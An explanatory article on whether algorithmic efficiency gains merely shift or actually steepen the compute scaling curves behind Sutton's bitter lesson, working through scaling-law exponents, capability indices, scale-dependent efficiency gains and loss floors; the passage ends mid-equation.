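# Does algorithmic efficiency change the scaling slope behind the bitter lesson, and how is that measured?

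## What does the bitter lesson say, and which slope is in question?

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton looked back over 70 years of artificial intelligence research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that they beat, by a large margin, methods in which researchers write their own understanding of a problem into the program. In January 2020, a group mostly at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, which are formulas that predict how fast a model's errors shrink as developers train it with more computation. The slope of such a formula measures how much the model improves with extra computation.

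Developers have since found ways to reach a given level of ability with far less computation. Researchers disagree about whether those savings only move the curve or also change its slope, partly because they use "the slope" for at least four different relations.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton drew on four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture how good players understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search, examining enormous numbers of continuations on special hardware. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, and its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models,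 a statistical method that needed much more computation. Early computer vision researchers searched images for edges or simple geometric solids. The field later dropped these methods for neural networks that assume little about images beyond convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in the picture) and a few invariances.

Sutton sees the same pattern in all these histories. Researchers build what they know into a system, and it helps right away. Later the approach plateaus, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search (trying many possibilities) or learning (adjusting a system to data or experience). He thinks relying on knowledge and relying on computation tend to conflict in practice, though they need not in principle. Working on one takes researchers' time away from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system until it makes poor use of extra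 computation.

Sutton attributes the lesson to the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation", a generalisation of Moore's law. Researchers tend to plan as if their computation were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

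The writer Michael Nielsen replied that the chess case is less pure than it looks. IBM's Deep Blue, Kasparov's opponent, evaluated up to roughly 200 million positions per second, but it judged them with about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One of these features, about rooks placed behind a pawn that could capture, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that the approach of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

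Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" contains no curve or exponent. It says that knowledge-based methods improve early and then plateau, while general methods keep improving. To calculate when one overtakes the other, a reader would need to know where each starts and how fast each improves with computation, and Sutton gives neither. He attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation, which is separate from how much performance a given amount of computation yields.

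The price of computation is still falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. Yet the compute used to train leading language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard of November 2026. These figures cover different periods but are roughly consistent (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2). They suggest that, on a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and larger budgets account for the rest. So the supply of computation now depends more on developers' willingness to spend than Sutton's account suggests, and that willingness depends on what they expect to get for their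 money.

### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law for training relates two quantities. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

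The other quantity is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten, and a loss of zero would require the model to be certain of every token.

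Kaplan's group trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute. In a power law, multiplying compute by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor. On logarithmic axes this gives a straight line, and the exponent is the steepness of that line. The exponent for compute was about 0.050, so each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, mattered very little by comparison. That result fits Sutton's argument, though the group compared shapes only within a single architecture, the Transformer.

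Such a line cannot continue forever, because no model can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero, but they left this floor out of their formula. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) included it. The floor, called the irreducible loss, is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Only the loss above it, the reducible loss, follows the power law. Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they estimate it along with the rest of the curve, and it differs from one body of text to another.

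The loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and training data. The same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best split. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. At every budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. These minimum losses form the compute-optimal frontier, which is the lowest loss reachable at each level of compute. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion along this frontier, whereas Kaplan's group had favoured putting most of the extra compute into larger models.

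Their formula for the loss has one term for model size N and one for the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, and their fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. When the developer splits each budget as well as possible, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). The formula then reduces to one in compute alone, with A now standing for a different constant:

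L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute and α is the exponent, which is about 0.154 for Hoffmann's figures. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), for example, still uses this form.

A more recent fit shows what the exponent means in practice. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small modern Transformers on web text and obtained α = 0.093, with A = 86.2 and E = 1.9. A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.807, which is a fall of about 19%. Put into numbers, their line runs like this:

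| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 2.80 | 4.70 | |
| 10^17 | 2.26 | 4.16 | 11% |
| 10^18 | 1.83 | 3.73 | 10% |
| 10^19 | 1.47 | 3.37 | 9% |

Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the last two rows extrapolate the line beyond the experiments. Halving the reducible loss at this exponent takes about 1,700 times as much compute. A small change in α therefore matters a good deal over the many powers of ten of compute between an experiment of this size and a commercial model.

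The last column also shows why two exponents are comparable only if the floor is treated the same way in both. Kaplan's exponent of 0.050 describes total loss and Hoffmann's 0.154 describes reducible loss, so the difference is not evidence that scaling became three times as steep within two years. According to the survey of exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a pure power law fitted to the total loss in Hoffmann's data also gives about 0.05. The table shows the same effect, with reducible loss falling by 19% at every step and total loss by roughly half that. Even when the floor is treated the same way, the text and the way it is split into tokens can differ. Gundlach and colleagues list both as differences between their setup and Hoffmann's.

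### Four relations that people call "the slope"

In the strict sense, scaling laws describe how loss changes with compute, with α as the slope. A weakness of this relation is that loss doesn't directly measure what users care about, which is whether a model can do a given task.

Measuring capability against compute comes closer to that. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are awkward for this because each covers a narrow range of difficulty and models soon reach the top of it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)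 applies the same approach on a rescaled range. Epoch AI builds it from benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute or release date.

When Ho and colleagues set their capability scores beside training compute, they found a roughly straight line:

capability = k · log(compute) + b

The slope k determines how many capability units are added when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, averaging 0.168. At that average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 on their scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The researchers set the scale by fixing the values of one reference benchmark, and neither k nor the unit has a meaning outside that scale. k is also a different quantity from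 α, although both describe straight lines on a chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Ho and colleagues count efficiency gains as increases in b and hold k constant. They acknowledge that better algorithms could also change k, and that they had too little data to test this.

When most people say that AI is speeding up, they mean a third relation, capability against calendar time. On data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The trend for earlier, non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Neither axis measures compute. Larger training budgets, better algorithms and longer reasoning at the time of use all raise the score, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

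Another slope is the decline in the price customers pay for a fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that this price falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. Epoch AI had earlier found declines of 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance chosen. These prices reflect the cost of running a finished model, including chip prices, as well as profit margins, so they can fall steeply without any change in how training works.

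An efficiency gain can make capability rise faster over time without changing the slope of loss or capability against compute. Suppose that every year someone finds a method that reaches any given loss with a third of the compute, a threefold "compute-equivalent gain". On the chart of loss against compute, the line shifts sideways each year and α stays at 0.093. On the chart of capability against compute, if k is 0.168, b rises by about 0.18 units a year and k stays the same. With training compute growing fivefold a year, capability would rise by about 0.27 units a year without the new methods and about 0.45 with them, which is two-thirds faster. The price of a given level of performance would probably fall faster too, since developers could train smaller models to the same standard.

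Researchers who ask whether efficiency has changed the scaling slope are asking about α on the compute-optimal frontier. Where only benchmark scores exist, k is a rougher substitute. The ECI could rise faster, or prices could collapse, whether α has grown or stayed the same since 2020.

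## Why do some researchers say that efficiency undercuts the bitter lesson?

About a week after Sutton published his essay in March 2019, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that AI still relied on human ingenuity, and that the computation Sutton was counting on was becoming too expensive. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker later pointed out that small models often beat much larger ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model with a very low reported training cost, and many people concluded that leading AI systems needed far fewer chips than they had assumed.

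### Ingenuity moved into the network and the data

Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that image recognition was a poor example for Sutton to use. Convolutional networks work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train. The networks of the time also lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know stop signs are red. Developers could try to fix this with a bigger, better-labelled training set, but people would have to produce the labels, and Brooks thought that built in human knowledge just as much as programming it would.

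He also thought Sutton ignored costs, and proposed judging AI methods by "the total cost of any solution". By 2019 only very large companies could afford to train many of the leading networks. Computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Some chip designers told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Buyers of AI chips haven't seen that slowdown, at least per dollar, as Epoch AI estimates a recent doubling time of 1.7 years. His worry about who can pay has held up better. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) similarly argues that the resources large models need are growing faster than the available compute.

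Much of the ingenuity Brooks described is compatible with the bitter lesson, though. Sutton objected to programming in "how we think we think", meaning researchers' own ideas about chess, speech or space. He wanted researchers to build "meta-methods" that discover such structure themselves, and he did not object to convolution. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, contains no facts about images or language. If researchers design one that halves the compute needed for a given result, they have made a general method more efficient.

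Brooks's point about data is harder to answer and has grown stronger with time. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, attributes part of the recent benchmark gains to the billions of dollars that developers pay doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers. He compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' rules directly into code. Such gains would appear as "efficiency" in any comparison of training compute, because the experts' labour isn't counted in FLOP.

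Whether efficiency undercuts the bitter lesson depends on which version of the lesson is meant. The ICLR blog post *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes a "soft" reading, in which approaches that rely on computation have historically beaten those that rely on human knowledge, from a "hard" one, in which scale is all you need. Any large efficiency gain counts against the hard reading, but it counts against the soft reading only if it comes from human knowledge of the task.

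### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued against laws that single out AI models by their training compute, such as the European Union's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Such laws make sense only if compute is a good predictor of what a model can do. Hooker granted that scaling had been the least risky way to improve a model, but thought Sutton's bitter lesson could not explain some recent results. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

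To check that these weren't isolated cases, Hooker looked at two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Using 13 billion parameters as the dividing line, she counted the larger models that scored below the best smaller one, and found that their number rose over time. She attributes the rise to developers learning to get more from each operation, through techniques such as removing duplicate and low-quality text from the training data or training models further on examples of instructions and good responses. In her view, architecture and optimization now determine the "rate of return" on a unit of compute, and that rate matters most for the pace of progress.

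In her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss on held-out text, while performance on actual tasks often follows irregular curves. She adds that researchers fit many scaling curves to only a few models, which makes the predictions statistically weak. She expects future progress to come from computation at the time of use, synthetic data that developers can adjust as they go, and better interfaces between people and models. She has a commercial stake in this view because she co-founded Adaption Labs, which she told TechCrunch is built on the idea that scaling language models has become inefficient.

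Her examples show that parameter count is a bad proxy for ability. They are weaker evidence about compute, because training compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on. Meta reported training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers reported 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. The smaller model had under a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, which is still an impressive reduction but a much smaller one. BLOOM's developers trained it on only about two tokens per parameter, when the results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest roughly 20. A smaller model trained on more text with the same compute would probably have been stronger.

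The examples also compare newer small models with older large ones. These comparisons are good evidence that methods improved in between, but measuring the effect of extra compute requires comparing models of different sizes built with the same methods. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 alongside the small one, and the larger model scored higher on Meta's benchmarks. Rapid improvement in methods would produce Hooker's leaderboard trend even if the slope never changed, because every large model would eventually be compared with a small one built using two more years of improvements.

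Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach a similar conclusion from scaling laws. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, they argue that the returns to compute shrink so much that developers with small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, even if the richest companies increase their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

Suppose one developer always has 100 times the compute of another, and loss follows the fitted curve described earlier (α = 0.093). When the one with less compute uses 10^16 FLOP, the difference in loss between their models is 0.97. When it uses 10^24 FLOP, the difference is about 0.18, if the fit holds that far beyond the experiments behind it. However fast the compute of the larger developer grows, its lead can never exceed the smaller developer's reducible loss, which keeps falling as the smaller developer uses more compute.

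But α stays the same throughout this calculation. The convergence comes from the shape of a power law and would happen without any improvement in algorithms. It also depends on measuring the lead in units of loss. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a hundredfold lead in compute always equals about 0.77 units, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson offer evidence that differences in loss do track important capabilities. If they are wrong, users might never notice the convergence.

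### DeepSeek's cost figure

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, in one day. Commentators repeatedly said that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million.

That number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. This covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, the full cost of buying a cluster, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

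The efficiency was nonetheless real. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used more than ten times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek reported that V3 scored higher than Meta's model on most of the benchmarks it ran. The design that lets V3 skip most of its parameters is general and doesn't build in knowledge of any particular subject.

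The main reply to the investors' reading is that needing fewer FLOP for a result is like paying less for each FLOP. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a developer with a fixed budget gets the results the old method would have delivered with ten times as much compute. Chips at a tenth of the price would have the same effect, and Sutton gave the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made much the same argument that month about what he calls "compute multipliers".

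This reply depends on the tenfold saving persisting at larger budgets, which we can't establish from DeepSeek's one training run. It is clearer that developers didn't respond by buying less computation, given the growth in training compute described earlier.

### What Sutton has said since

Sutton doesn't regard the success of large language models as clear support for his lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described them as a way of using massive computation "up to the limits of the Internet" and of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. When Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience later, Sutton said that they could in principle, but that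 in practice it has always turned out badly, perhaps because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still apply once AI systems did the research, Sutton called it an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

Sutton's statements in 2026 bear more closely on efficiency. In a lecture that The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, covered in May, he again treated language models as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample to it. On a podcast later published as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he rejected the common misreading that researchers can do without sophisticated algorithms. He said "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation", as opposed to methods that scale with human input.

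A more efficient optimizer easily meets that standard, but in Sutton's view synthetic training data, which developers generate with other models or simulators, does not. He called it "a big mistake". His co-founder Khurram Javed explained that a human expert still has to decide which synthetic data is worth having. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that a developer could train on each dataset and see which one lowers the loss more. Javed replied that somebody still has to create the datasets, and that this work would stop if the engineers went on holiday. According to The Next Web's report on the podcast, Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

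Sutton's own plan relies on both more efficient algorithms and more efficient hardware. Oak Lab, his company with Javed, aims to build a continually learning system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks used for the brain. Sutton's timetable assumes that computation per watt doubles every 18 months, or grows about 100-fold in ten years. Better algorithms therefore have to bring the requirement down to 2,000 watts on today's hardware, and Javed thinks they can bring it lower.

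### Algorithms whose advantage grows with the problem

Computer scientists have a much older record of algorithms and hardware improving together. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, compiled this record from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped algorithms into 113 families, each of which solves one problem exactly, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem, n.

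Take a method that needs n² steps and a replacement that needs n·log n, with logarithms to base 2:

| Problem size n | Steps with n² | Steps with n·log n | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 times |

The same replacement gives a speedup 500 times greater on the larger problem, whereas halving the steps at every size would give a twofold speedup in both rows of the table. The replacement also makes extra computation more useful. In a million steps, the old method can handle a problem of size 1,000 and the new one about 63,000. With a hundred times as many steps, the maximum size grows 10 times for the old method and about 72 times for the new one, so someone with the better algorithm has more reason to buy a faster computer.

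Sherry and Thompson found this pattern across the whole collection. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% at one million and 28% at one billion. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18% of families at size one thousand and in 43% at one billion. Families varied widely, with nearly half barely improving and 14% improving by more than 1,000% a year. The researchers also checked whether the newer algorithms had larger fixed overheads that would cancel the gain, and mostly they didn't.

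How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Sherry and Thompson left out problems that have only approximate answers, such as predicting text. Unlike sorting, training a language model has no known minimum number of steps. Their results show that an algorithm's advantage can grow with scale, but not whether this happens with new training methods.

Many of these classical algorithms also came from people who understood the problem deeply, which is awkward for Sutton's argument. Nielsen's example is splitting large integers into prime factors, where human insight has contributed far more than Moore's law. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, a way of simulating particles on a grid. Cranmer says standard deep learning is almost hopeless there unless researchers build in the symmetries of the physics, and that learning without them seems to take much more data and compute,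 perhaps exponentially more. If the difference is exponential, the value of this hand-built knowledge rises with scale instead of reaching the plateau Sutton describes.

### Two claims that experiments can test

Some researchers think efficiency undercuts the bitter lesson because it replaces compute. They claim that once developers have better methods, further compute should add less than it used to. Suppose a new method needs a third of the old method's compute at 10^18 FLOP. If the claim is right, the saving should shrink at larger budgets, and the new method's curve should be flatter than the old one's. Showing that a model matches another trained with more compute is not enough to support this claim.

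The rival claim is that efficiency multiplies the value of compute. If so, the threefold saving in compute should be at least as large at 10^24 FLOP. If it stays threefold, better methods have the same effect as cheaper chips. If it grows, as it did for one training method in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), the new method gains more from each increase in compute than the old one did, and Sutton's case for scaling becomes stronger.

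## How does a shift of the curve differ from a change in its slope?

A new method's saving in compute holds at larger budgets if its loss curve runs parallel to the old one (a shift), but can change if the curve is steeper or flatter (a change of slope). Gundlach and colleagues make this distinction precise by treating the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

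### The gain as a function of compute

If the old method reaches a given loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with less compute, C/f(C), where f(C) is the efficiency gain. For example, if the old method used 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 10^17, then f(10^18) is 10. Most published efficiency figures are single values of f, and one value describes the whole function only if f is constant.

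When both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, that loss cancels and only the reducible parts have to match:

A_old · C^(−α_old) = A_new · (C/f)^(−α_new)

Raising both sides to the power −1/α_new leaves the new method's compute on its own:

C/f = (A_old/A_new)^(−1/α_new) · C^(α_old/α_new)

Dividing C by this gives the gain:

f(C) = C^(1 − α_old/α_new) · (A_old/A_new)^(1/α_new)

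If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every compute budget, whether a university laboratory's or the largest company's. For example, if α = 0.093 for both methods and the new one has 10% less reducible loss at any given compute, the gain is (1/0.9)^(1/0.093), or about 3.1. The gain is this large because the curve is so shallow that a modest improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute.

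If the new exponent is larger, the power of C is positive, so the gain grows without limit as budgets rise. If it is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below one, where the old method is better. The gain should shrink in this way if efficiency replaces compute.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to two kinds of language model, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) and the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Transformers, which replaced LSTMs after 2017, can directly access all the earlier tokens in a passage. The LSTM fit has A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, while the Transformer fit given earlier has A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Both fits have the same irreducible loss.

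With these numbers, the power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The other factor, (39.7/86.2)^(1/0.093), is only about 0.00024 because the Transformer has a larger A. The curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, and the formula predicts that the LSTM does better below that.

The answer also depends on whether the comparison starts from the LSTM's compute or the Transformer's. The middle column below shows f(C), the saving when a Transformer matches an LSTM trained with compute C. The right-hand column shows the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C.

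| Compute C (FLOP) | Saving when a Transformer matches the LSTM | Extra compute for an LSTM to match the Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 10^16 | 7 times | 15 times |
| 10^17 | 14 times | 37 times |
| 10^19 | 49 times | 220 times |
| 10^22 | 340 times | 3,200 times |

If the curves were parallel, the two columns would be identical. They differ almost tenfold at 10^22 FLOP, so the same fits make it correct to say either that Transformers are 340 times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP or that they are 3,200 times as efficient. This affects "effective compute", which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in LSTM terms, and the multiplier changes with the compute budget.

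Most of the table is extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and, at 40 tokens per parameter, took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train. The researchers fitted their lines only to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. So the 14-fold saving is at the edge of the experiments, the crossing point is a factor of 1,000 below the fitted range, and the 340-fold saving extends the LSTM's line by five powers of ten. The extrapolated values are sensitive to small errors in the exponents. Even rounding changes the results, since the researchers report gains of 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times at 2.5, while the rounded fits give 6.8 and 25.

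A method with a better slope can perform worse at small scale, although the exact crossing point shouldn't be taken literally. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, compare such a method to an algorithm that is faster on large problems but slower on small ones because of its large fixed overhead. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave a miniature Vision Transformer the same compute as a convolutional network from 1989 and found that the transformer performed poorly. A laboratory that tests new ideas only at small scale could therefore reject a method with a better slope.

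### A growing gain without a steeper frontier

A gain that grows with compute doesn't always mean that the best achievable curve has become steeper. For example, when developers switched from Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann's, they stopped building models that were too large for the amount of training text. They didn't change the architecture or the text itself.

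To calculate the gain from rebalancing, Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct and used it to work out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice at each compute budget. Their equation gives a gain of about 2.6 times at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. The gain shrinks and then grows because the Kaplan and Hoffmann recipes lead to similar models near 10^19 FLOP and increasingly different ones at smaller and larger budgets.

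Gundlach and colleagues describe this as scale-dependent progress rather than a simple exponent change, but at large budgets it behaves like an exponent change. Under Kaplan's advice, training data grows so slowly that the data shortage comes to dominate the loss, which then falls with an exponent of about 0.076 instead of 0.154. Putting these exponents into the formula above gives a gain proportional to C^0.51, which agrees with the approximation Gundlach and colleagues derive for large budgets.

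So the slope developers achieved could have roughly doubled at large scale, while the compute-optimal frontier did not move. Rebalancing brought developers back to the frontier. Someone who compared only models released before and after 2022 might mistake this for a change in α.

It is uncertain how much of this happened in practice, because Gundlach and colleagues don't know which recipe most developers followed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) offers some evidence that the largest models roughly followed Kaplan's advice, since OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM used only about 1.7 and 1.4 training tokens per parameter. It calculates its own estimate of the gain, which is 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and four times for models the size of PaLM. The gain rises over that range in both calculations, but at different rates.

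### Curves with different floors

The derivation above relies on the assumption that both methods approach the same irreducible loss. This is reasonable when they learn from the same unlimited supply of text. But a method can stop improving for other reasons, and then f may be undefined.

Suppose the old method levels off at a loss of 3.4 and the new one at 3.2. The new method can reach 3.3 with enough compute, but no multiple of that compute would get the old method there. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about image recognition, where early models might need "arbitrary amounts of compute" to match current ones. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, because the old models could have reached it with more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the improvement if the target is hard. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target could change one earlier estimate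 of the pace of progress by around a factor of ten.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text but did not limit compute. With the usual settings, larger models eventually got worse because they memorised the text. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values fixed this, and the loss then fell smoothly with model size towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Training several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated floor to 3.34, and to 3.27 after tuning. When both the number of models and their size could grow, the estimated floor fell to 3.17.

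These floors are extrapolations, but a group of eight averaged models actually reached a loss of 3.32. If the estimated floor of 3.43 for a single model is about right (it moved by at most 0.02 when the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds), no amount of compute would let a single model trained on the same text match that result, so the compute-equivalent gain of averaging is undefined here.

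Kim and colleagues then let the amount of text vary, repeating the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and plotted each recipe's best loss against the amount of data. All three recipes had nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and similar floors, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the exponents and floors are in fact equal, the formula for parallel curves applies with data in place of compute, and the best recipe needs less text by a constant factor. They estimate that factor at 5.17 for 200 million tokens. The same improvement lowers the floor when data is fixed and shifts the curve when data can grow. The researchers acknowledge that the fits are noisy, since each rests on four amounts of data.

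*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) includes this kind of floor in its formula. With a finite amount of text, even infinite compute can't lower the loss to the irreducible loss, and past a certain size larger models do worse. The gap between the lowest achievable loss and the irreducible loss closes as the data grows. A curve that flattens at large budgets may therefore mean that the developer is running out of text, even if α on the compute-optimal frontier hasn't changed.

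### The same models, two rates of progress

When a gain depends on scale, the speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, the design in DeepSeek's V3 that skips some of the model's parameters. Each model in the series uses more compute than the last, in line with historical growth, but the method stays the same.

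Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it doesn't grow at all, because the researchers assume the mixture of experts is worth a constant factor of two. The 63% comes entirely from moving to larger budgets, where the gap between Transformers and LSTMs is wider. (The exact rate is uncertain. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rounded fits give 48% when that growth applies to the LSTM's budget and 73% when it applies to the Transformer's.)

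The zero in this example is less certain than the point it illustrates. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, cites two other studies that found larger gains from mixtures of experts. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain kept rising with compute. If they are right, the series would show some yearly progress against dense Transformers too. It would still show none against the first model's own method, because a method's gain over itself is always a factor of one.

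When efficiency gains depend on scale, a claim such as "training efficiency triples every year" is incomplete without the reference algorithm and the compute budget. Neither would affect the growth rate if all gains were scale-independent. With scale-dependent gains, the rate measured against an old method can be large even if nothing has improved on the methods developers already use.

### Slope against compute and slope against time

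The capability scale of Ho and colleagues offers a simple way to separate progress per unit of compute from progress per year. If every efficiency gain is a pure shift, then

capability = k · log(compute × efficiency)

up to a constant. Here efficiency is the gain over a fixed older method, so the product in brackets is effective compute. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the equation becomes k · log(compute) + k · log(efficiency). If both quantities grow by a constant factor each year, capability rises each year by

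k · [log(yearly growth in compute) + log(yearly growth in efficiency)]

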